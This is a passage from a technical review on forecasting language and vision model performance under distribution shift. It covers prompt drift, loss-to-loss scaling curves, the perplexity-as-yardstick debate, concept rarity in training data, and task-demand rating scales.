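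Some errors rose and fell with the seasons. A network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger yearly cycle of errors than one trained on a full year. A model with seasonal errors can become accurate again without being changed.

Vela and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model's error stays below twice its starting value, as a function of age. This is the closest their study comes to a survival curve for metal parts. They plotted it for two data sets, and the curves differed between models and between data sets. An engineer could not use these results to measure ageing on one task and apply the constants to another.

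Their interpretation goes further than the evidence. They describe ageing as a separate phenomenon that data drift may trigger but doesn't fully explain, and they place its true causes in the models. The contrast between the network and the linear regression shows that the same drift can degrade one model but not another. But a frozen model's expected error can't change unless the data do. Choosing random start dates averages over eras without removing the change between t₀ and the test date, and a series with no abrupt jumps can still drift. The relative error also exaggerates the ageing of good models, because their starting errors are small.

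More recent work on images and text also finds that the decline depends on the model. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on later periods, using a century of American school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The models with the highest ID accuracy declined fastest, because they relied on fine details that changed over time. Pretrained networks with frozen weights started lower and declined more gradually. A model that declines faster may still be the better choice if it starts far enough ahead to stay ahead until the next retraining.

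Other shifts may be harder for tabular models than the passage of time. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models, including foundation models pretrained on many tables, on 142 data sets. In its tests, the foundation models remained competitive on later data when they had at most 100,000 training rows, but older methods beat them when the test rows came from unseen groups, such as a new hospital or country.

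### Changing prompts to language models

The prompts a chat model receives change as users gain experience and new users arrive. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this change using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. The paper builds 192 settings in which the training and test prompts differ in one respect: when people wrote them, where they wrote them, or what kind of user wrote them. It groups users by how early they started and how many prompts they sent per day.

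They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. For each test setting, they also fine-tuned an oracle model on data from that setting. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The abstract's "73% average loss" is the share of these comparisons that the model fine-tuned on the old setting lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose 100% of its comparisons but might still be quite useful.

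The table gives averages over the three base models. MAUVE measures the similarity of two collections of prompts from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same data scored 0.96. The published shares don't quite add up to 100%.

| What changed | Settings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

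The loss from the passage of time is modest. Leaving out ties, the older model lost about 54% of the comparisons, against 50% for two equally good models. Part of the contrast with the other rows comes from the design. For example, one model trained on months 0 to 3 was compared with an oracle trained on months 0 to 7, so about half of the oracle's data came from the model's training months. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's data came from the new setting.

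The near-total losses between user groups are harder to explain, because those prompts had shifted least. Heavy users often sent variations on a single template, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum also do not report loss rates for two models trained on random samples, which would have shown how one-sided the judge's verdicts are without any shift.

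Measured shift predicted the loss rate reasonably well over time. As the gap between training and test months grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise, although Seegmiller and Preum give no correlation coefficient. For user groups and places, they say only that MAUVE and the loss rate were frequently correlated. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had a MAUVE of 0.54, far above the average for places, and lost 77% of their comparisons instead of 88%.

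MAUVE does not predict loss rates across the three kinds of change. At a MAUVE of 0.54, the loss rate was 77% for Tokyo and California but 44% for the average shift over time. User groups had the highest similarity of the three but almost the highest loss rate. An operator could perhaps use MAUVE to notice that this month's prompts have moved further from the training data than last month's, but would need judged comparisons for each kind of change to turn the score into an expected loss.

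## Language models: predicting performance on one dataset from another

Having a judge compare answers one by one, as in the study of changing prompts, is expensive and gives a coarse result. Language models also have a finer measure, the loss, which is a number for how badly a model predicts a text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to the fourth. Do the same for every token in the text, take the negative natural logarithms and average them:

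loss = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens that actually came next, its loss is 1.54. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 4.6, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice among 4.6 tokens.

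Computing the loss requires no labels, because the text itself contains the right answers. If a model's loss on one text predicted its loss on another, and the second loss predicted how many questions the model answers correctly, a developer could forecast a model's results before building it.

### One loss predicts another

The first step works well. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, plotted models' loss on one dataset against their loss on another and found that the points follow a shifted power law:

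L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given collection of text could reach on those datasets. K and κ are constants fitted to the data. After subtracting E_x and E_y from the respective losses, the curve is a straight line with slope κ on logarithmic axes.

The formula follows if each loss falls towards its floor as a power of the computing power C used in training, so that L_x = E_x + A·C^(−α) and L_y = E_y + B·C^(−β). Solving the first equation for C and substituting into the second gives the shifted power law with κ = β/α, so κ measures how fast the second loss approaches its floor relative to the first. With illustrative values of κ = 0.8, K = 1.2, E_x = 2 and E_y = 2.5, lowering the loss on the first dataset from 3.0 to 2.5 halves its distance from the floor. On the second dataset, the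 distance shrinks to 0.5^0.8, or about 57%, of what it was, and the loss falls from 3.7 to about 3.2.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They varied the training text, how text is split into tokens, the architecture, the model's size, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the settings of the training algorithm, one at a time. Only changing the training text moved the curve much. The table compares two architectures with little in common, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model), each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. On the question sets, the loss measures only how badly the model predicts the correct answer, given the question. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects.

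| Training text | Architecture | Average loss, five general text collections | Average loss, five question sets | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
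| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

Changing the architecture moves the average loss on questions by at most 0.16. Changing the training text from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers it by more than 0.7, although the loss on general text hardly changes. The models trained on The Pile predict general text best but are far worse on MMLU than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. This matches earlier experiments on CLIP, which found that the training data rather than the design explained robustness on images.

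Some downloaded models did not fall on the curve, possibly because their first and last layers shared one set of weights. Checkpoints from very early in training fit poorly on some datasets. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly. The models the team trained itself were small, and it excluded runs that used Adam, a common training algorithm, because most of those runs never converged.

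The curve has one advantage over the accuracy line for images as a forecasting tool. A developer can fit K and κ on small, cheap models and apply them to a larger model of another design, provided that all the models train on the same text. This condition is a serious limitation for the companies with the largest models, because they keep changing the mix of text they train on, and each change may require a new curve. Raschka names the share of code in that mix as one of the things these companies are still working out.

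### From loss to right answers

A low loss on the correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model picks it. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, yet the power law described its loss there as well as on other datasets.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the right answer to a question and 0.12 to the most likely wrong answer. After more training, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.18. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.90, but the model is still wrong. Later, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.17, and the model is right. The loss fell steadily throughout, while accuracy on this question stayed at zero and then jumped. Loss depends only on the right answer's probability, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, so a smooth loss curve does not determine the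 shape of the accuracy curve.

Some researchers have nevertheless found that accuracy is close to a linear function of the loss x after an exponential transformation:

accuracy = a·e^(cx) + b

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this holds on 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to argue that language models scale reliably. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the others, accuracy either fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The last pattern is the worst for forecasting, since there is no sign of the rise in the small models' results.

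Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another web collection. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the two groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one of these losses and the C4 models looked better with the other. Effective robustness has the same problem, since the choice of "familiar" data could put the same image models above or below the line.

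Small differences in setup had similar effects. Another group also tested ten of the tasks and found a different trend on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. One known difference is that the first study offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the first study found a trend, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

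The BoolQ case is also a reason to treat the 39% figure with caution. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models or a better score, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. The result is still discouraging for developers, who have to forecast with the models and scores they have. They need to check the curve for each task, and may not be able to reproduce a curve that someone else found on the same task.

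### The late-2026 argument over loss as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI only harness an ability that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He concludes that developers should compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code.

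According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published losses, excluding an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

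OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. If the recent rate continued, a model at 0.76 would have a successor at 0.70 in under five months. This extrapolation predicts when a model will reach a given loss, but not what it will be able to do there, and people have a poor record of predicting that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A stress in megapascals is useful because a tested curve converts it into a lifetime, whereas people have so far matched abilities to losses only after models reached them.

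Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's loss curve and several objections. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Figures illustrating this appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The right-hand column is a capability index from Anthropic.

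| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal losses, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz similarly observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together on the published graph, although they are almost three years apart.

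Distribution shift may also make the test loss a misleading measure of ability. The test text is OpenAI's code, and critics have pointed out that recent models train on more code than older ones did. The test would then be closer to the training data of each new model, and part of the drop in loss would come from familiarity with code rather than greater ability. Mowshowitz mentions two more doubts, that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the test set is small.

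Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested some of this on 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their losses on three mixtures of text (web pages, code, and miscellaneous material), all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and his result changed little depending on which one he used. This weakens the worry about code, at least for these models. On single datasets, the correlations were sometimes weaker.

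Ivanov then used each model's loss and release date to predict its score on another capability index, from the research group Epoch AI. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved overall. As Ivanov notes, it is unknown whether the proportion is similar for the leading companies' closed models.

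His regression also shows what goes wrong if one leaves the date out. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss falls by 0.05 a year while scores rise by 13.3 points, and that 6.9 of those points come from better reinforcement learning and other improvements after pretraining. The loss then accounts for the other 6.4 points, or 128 points per unit of loss. Someone who regressed scores on loss alone would credit it with all 13.3 points and get a slope of 266, twice the true value. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In general,

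slope from loss alone = true slope + c/d

where c is the yearly gain at a fixed loss, d is the yearly fall in loss, and both slopes count points gained per unit by which the loss falls. The inflated slope predicts well for as long as the two kinds of progress advance together. It fails when they separate. If a company held its loss constant, the regression on loss alone would predict no progress at all, and the actual rate in this example would be 6.9 points a year. The missing English-fluency column in the census data caused the same kind of trouble.

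The exchange supports only a limited use of loss. It is probably a good guide to the relative strength of models from one company that had a similar second stage of training and were tested on the same text. Ivanov notes that developers could also raise loss on purpose. In his extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

### Does robustness on one test carry over to another?

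All these forecasts concern a model's overall performance. A separate question is whether a model that does unusually well under one shift, given its performance on familiar data, will also do so under another. Image models mostly did not, as robustness to artificial corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model's performance on one dataset predicts its performance on another. It uses natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. There are many datasets for this task, made in different ways. SNLI uses sentences based on image captions, MNLI covers ten genres of speech and writing, and RTE is a general set. HANS, ANLI and PAWS are adversarial. HANS targets three simple rules of thumb,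 people wrote ANLI to fool existing models, and PAWS has sentence pairs with scrambled words.

In one study, models from the OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters), OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) and SmolLM (3 billion) families were fine-tuned on 32 to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested on seven other datasets. Accuracy on one shifted dataset was a poor predictor of accuracy on another. For example, OPT 30B fine-tuned on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

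Raw accuracies on different tests tend to rise together because a better model does better on all of them. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and calculated each one's effective robustness on every shifted test, measured relative to a fitted curve. The partial correlation of two tests is the correlation between their effective robustness values across checkpoints. It is positive if checkpoints that score above the curve on one test also tend to do so on the other.

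There was no consistent sign. The table gives the partial correlations for two pairs of tests, after fine-tuning on MNLI and on SNLI.

| Model | RTE and PAWS (MNLI) | RTE and PAWS (SNLI) | HANS and ANLI (MNLI) | HANS and ANLI (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.28 | −0.64 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| OPT 13B | 0.52 | −0.26 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| OPT 30B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
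| SmolLM 3B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.99 | −0.58 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.93 | −0.12 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The correlation between performance on RTE and PAWS changes sign depending on the model family, the model size within a family, and the fine-tuning dataset. The correlation between HANS and ANLI is more consistent: it is positive in 15 of the 16 cases, perhaps because both datasets expose a reliance on superficial cues. But a search through all the pairs will turn up a few consistent ones by chance, so this pattern would need to be tested on new models.

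Newer models may be more consistent. On average, SmolLM had higher partial correlations than OPT 2.7B, which is about the same size. But the correlations also depended on the fine-tuning data. All 21 of SmolLM's correlations were positive after fine-tuning on MNLI, but 9 were negative after fine-tuning on SNLI.

There are two reasons to be careful with the individual numbers. First, many of the accuracies are close to 50%, and a model that is mostly guessing can still drift towards answering "yes" more often. This would raise its score on a test where "yes" is usually right and lower it where "no" is, which could produce a strong correlation of either sign without any change in what the model understands. Boglioni and colleagues did not test for this. Second, the curve f matters. Boglioni and colleagues (2025) called the choice between a straight line and a flexible curve minor in the preprint,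 but in the published version they stress that the flexible one fits better, with an average R² of 0.62 against 0.45. Tests with a better fit tended to have higher partial correlations, so part of the disorder may come from poorly fitting curves.

The study covers one task and no model above about 32 billion parameters, and the team could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. It also compares checkpoints within a fine-tuning run, which is different from comparing finished models, where the largest tended to lead on many of the tests. Still, the result undermines the common habit of reporting good performance on a single shifted test as evidence that a model is robust in general.

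### Rewritten questions and flipped answers

Rewriting a test is the most direct way to create a small shift with known answers. Two sets of school mathematics problems made this method popular in 2024. GSM1k consists of new problems written to match GSM8K, an older and widely used set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the strongest models of the time lost little accuracy. GSM-Symbolic turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further, by up to 65% for some models, when the problem contained an extra clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

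Those drops come from models far weaker than the ones that now produce new mathematics, so they should not serve as estimates for current models. By July 2026, putting irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions caused little change in the overall accuracy of state-of-the-art models. But many individual answers do change. Even made-up words of random letters turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

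Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. When irrelevant text is added, it gets 30 of those wrong and 28 of the others right. Accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 89.8%, even though 58 answers have switched between right and wrong. If G is the number of answers that become right, Λ the number that become wrong, and n the number of questions, the change in accuracy is (G − Λ)/n, while the share of questions affected is (G + Λ)/n. Benchmark results normally include only the change in accuracy, which can be zero however many questions are affected.

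The affected questions also mostly differ from model to model, so knowing which questions are unstable for one model is little help in predicting where another will fail. Image classifiers, by contrast, tended to fail on the same pictures, which is part of why their accuracies lined up so well. How often a language model's answers flip depends on the kind and length of the added text, how much computation the model uses to answer, and its stage of development, so a rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

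If as many answers flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the flips don't matter to an operator who cares about the total number of errors. They do matter to someone who relies on one particular answer, or who has checked a model on critical questions and expects the same answers when those questions come at the end of a long email. A developer can measure these flips by asking each question several times with different irrelevant text around it and counting how many answers change.

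## Rarity in the training data and task demands as predictors of failure

A language model's loss and the agreement between classifiers describe average performance on a whole dataset. A more specific measure would predict how likely a pretrained model is to get a particular question, or a particular kind of object, wrong. Researchers have tried two such measures: how rare something is in the training data, and how demanding a question is.

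### Counting concepts in the training data

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the objects that CLIP classifies without labelled examples had appeared in its training data. The researchers took 4,029 concepts, mostly class names such as "goldfish", from 27 test collections. They searched the training captions for each concept, used an image-tagging network to look for it in the pictures, and counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in both.

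Across ten CLIP models, average accuracy on a concept rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

Here f is the number of matching pairs and b is the gain in percentage points for every tenfold increase in f. The table shows accuracy (%) for one network design trained on four data sets. The last column is a least-squares slope fitted to the four columns before it.

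| Training set (pairs) | No matches | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million) | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 9.2 |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.8 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.2 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.0 |

For the CC-12M model, a is about 18.5. A concept with 30 matching pairs should then have an accuracy of about 34%, one with 300 pairs 45%, and one with 3,000 pairs 56%. Reaching 70% would take about 59,000 pairs, nearly 2,000 times as many as the first concept has. This puts most concepts at a disadvantage, since over two-thirds of them had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the training set.

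The figure of 59,000 is already outside the range where the line holds. For models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dips above about 10,000 pairs. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that the most frequent words are often ambiguous ("watch", "bear", "face") or very broad, so a high count for "dog" gives little information about any one breed.

The trend persisted in a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test data, and in models trained on 30 million synthetic images, so near-copies of the test images don't fully explain it.

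### The same count means different things for different models

Within one model, the number of matching training pairs is a reasonable guide to which concepts the model will handle poorly, but the relationship has to be refitted for another model. Accuracy on concepts with fewer than ten matches is 12% for the CC-3M model and 52% for the LAION model. Using a concept's share of the training set instead would make the mismatch worse, because a few pairs are a far smaller share of 400 million than of 3 million.

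The LAION model also scores 52% on concepts with no matches. The search probably missed some concepts that were in the training data, because Udandarao and colleagues set their tagging network to avoid false matches even if that meant missing true ones. The model may also have learned from related concepts.

Model size also affects how much accuracy drops on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of the rarest concepts, including wormsnakes, eggnog and particular aircraft. A small CLIP model trained on 2 billion LAION pairs scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on the rare concepts. The largest model trained on the same data scored 80.1% and 63.5%, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to 17 with no change in how often the concepts appeared in training. Some of the gap may not be due to rarity, since many of the rare concepts are bird species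 and aircraft types that are hard to tell apart.

The straight line also does not show how well the count predicts performance on a single concept, because each point averages over a bin of concepts and so hides the scatter within it. One exception to the rule comes from a language model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the open model OLMo-7B, given five worked examples, was 84% accurate at naming the constellation a star belongs to, even though the stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training text.

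Counting concepts requires the training data, which is private for most leading models, but a public collection can partly substitute for it. Concept counts in the table's four data sets correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.97, so a concept that is rare in one web collection tends to be rare in others. A user could guess which concepts are risky for a closed model, but would still need test results from that model to estimate a and b.

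### Answers that are improbable as text

The answer to a task can also be rare. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter has been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words.

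GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in a shift cipher correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The probability of the input mattered less: GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones. Task frequency also mattered. A shift of 13 letters is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded one sentence correctly when it was shifted by 13 letters, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered incorrectly with "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

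Decoding a cipher can be pictured as weighing two kinds of evidence, the letters and how probable each candidate sentence is as English. Suppose a model reads the cipher unreliably, so that the letters favour the right sentence over a more ordinary one by only 20 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as probable as English, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for the wrong sentence. If a better model reads the letters well enough to favour the right sentence by 2,000 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 1 for the right one. The better model makes fewer mistakes, but they should still fall mostly on improbable sentences.

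*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original tests, but it returned when the researchers made the tests harder, such as by having the model sort words that all began with the letter i. Forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a rarer task than using the first letters, took the model far more tokens, though its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% versus 100%).

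These error rates come from models from 2023 and 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The direction of the effect might still hold, as might the lesson that a test can't reveal the effect when a model scores nearly perfectly on it.

One advantage of using the answer's probability as a load variable, instead of a concept count, is that anyone can estimate it with an open language model. But the estimate requires the right answer, which a user who needs to ask doesn't have. In practice, the measure therefore works only for comparing kinds of answer, such as part numbers and ordinary sentences.

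### Rating what a question demands

The second candidate is the demands of the task, which can be rated without the training data or the answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning or attention, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or online, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. A 19th number records how hard the answer is to guess.

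Each level of each scale has a written description with three example questions. The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues did not calibrate this rule on a population. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to do so, using human test results that a language model helps adjust to represent the world's population.

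GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 question-scale combinations, with three people on each. The raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random ratings. With six levels, 0.83 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a level between raters, or, by the rule of thumb, a factor of five in how many people could answer. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus the raters reached after discussing their differences averaged 0.86.

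This is good agreement for such abstract qualities, although the human raters belonged to the team that developed the scales and so were not independent. In a later version published in *Nature* under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also tried two other rating models. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the consensus nearly as well (0.83), while a much smaller Llama model agreed less (0.74) and gave moderately worse predictions.

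### A curve for each ability

With the ratings in hand, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on all the questions and plotted each model's success rate against each demand. To stop other demands from distorting the plot, they counted a question at level l only if none of its other demands was above l. They then fitted a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − θ)))

Here d is the demand, k sets the steepness, and θ is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B on natural science, θ was 4.3. If k were 1, this model would correctly answer about 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

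Of the regularities found for neural networks, this one looks most like an S–N curve, because the load is a property of the question and the constants are properties of the model. Adding harder questions to a test lowers the model's average score but should not change θ. This regularity also helps explain why a model can do well on one mathematics test and badly on another. A distilled DeepSeek model with reasoning abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where typical demands on those scales are 0 to 2, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where they are around 4 or 5.

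That last score is lower than any single curve would suggest, since a model should succeed half the time when a demand equals its ability. But a hard question usually has several demands. If a model had an even chance of meeting each of three demands, independently, it would succeed on one question in eight.

### Predicting success on new tasks and benchmarks

To combine the demands, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a set of decision trees) for each language model to predict, from a question's 19 numbers, the probability that the language model will answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text directly, a fine-tuned Llama model and a random forest that uses an average of word vectors. The table gives each predictor's AUC for distinguishing questions the language model gets right from those it gets wrong. The averages cover all 15 language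 models and give more weight to the stronger ones.

| Predictor | Tasks seen in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, average | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word vectors, average | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Demand ratings, GPT-4o only | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand ratings, o1 only | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The forest with word vectors did slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned a shortcut, associating certain words with failure on the old ones. Predictions based on the demand ratings were much better. Their probabilities were also fairly accurate, as predicted success rates on new benchmarks differed from actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average.

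Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on tasks seen in training. AUC does not measure the share of predictions that are correct, and GPT-4o's AUC on new tasks was 0.85.

A second method gives similar results over a narrower range. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 models on one mathematics benchmark and used them to predict the models' answers on another. Average AUCs for the six pairs of benchmarks were between 0.77 and 0.86.

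### Newer models and the top of the scale

A new model needs its own set of curves, just as a new alloy needs its own tests. But the load scale and the shape of the curve must carry over from one model to the next, and the evidence that they do is weaker for stronger models. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study.

The difference affects how many failures a user can avoid by withholding the questions a model is predicted to get wrong. The estimates below assume that the predictions for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. GPT-4o got about 29% of the questions wrong. Withholding the 29% with the lowest predicted success would avoid about 62% of its failures and cut the error rate on the rest to 15%. o1 got 16% wrong, and withholding the lowest 16% would avoid only about 35% of its failures and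 cut the error rate on the rest to 12%.

Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions, and the best models did still succeed often at level 5. The shortage is hard to see in the curve fit because half of the fit's weight comes from an assumed success rate of zero at level 20, where there are no questions. This assumption heavily affects the estimated ability of a model that still does well at level 5, but hardly affects the estimate for a model that fails at level 4.

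Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10. Questions at these levels may be difficult to rate, because some of the human raters' disagreements already came from questions beyond their expertise. Current models, which produce new mathematics, make many of their mistakes at these levels.

### Failures that the ratings cannot separate

The random forest predicts the same chance of success for any two questions with the same 19 ratings, so it cannot account for failures that depend on anything else about the question. For example, two messages in the same cipher require the same reasoning, but GPT-4's accuracy depended strongly on how probable the decoded sentence was. The atypicality scale might capture part of this dependence, since it is in effect an estimate of rarity made without access to the training data. However, it rates how familiar the question is,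 while GPT-4's accuracy varied with the probability of the answer.

Shortcuts pose the same difficulty. A pneumonia model that relies on cues from the hospital's scanner can fail on an X-ray that is easy to read, so a rating of the X-ray's difficulty would not predict the failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to propensities, which are what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Relying on a shortcut is a propensity, so a propensity scale might predict some of these failures.

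## Longer tasks and more uses: failure rates of language-model agents

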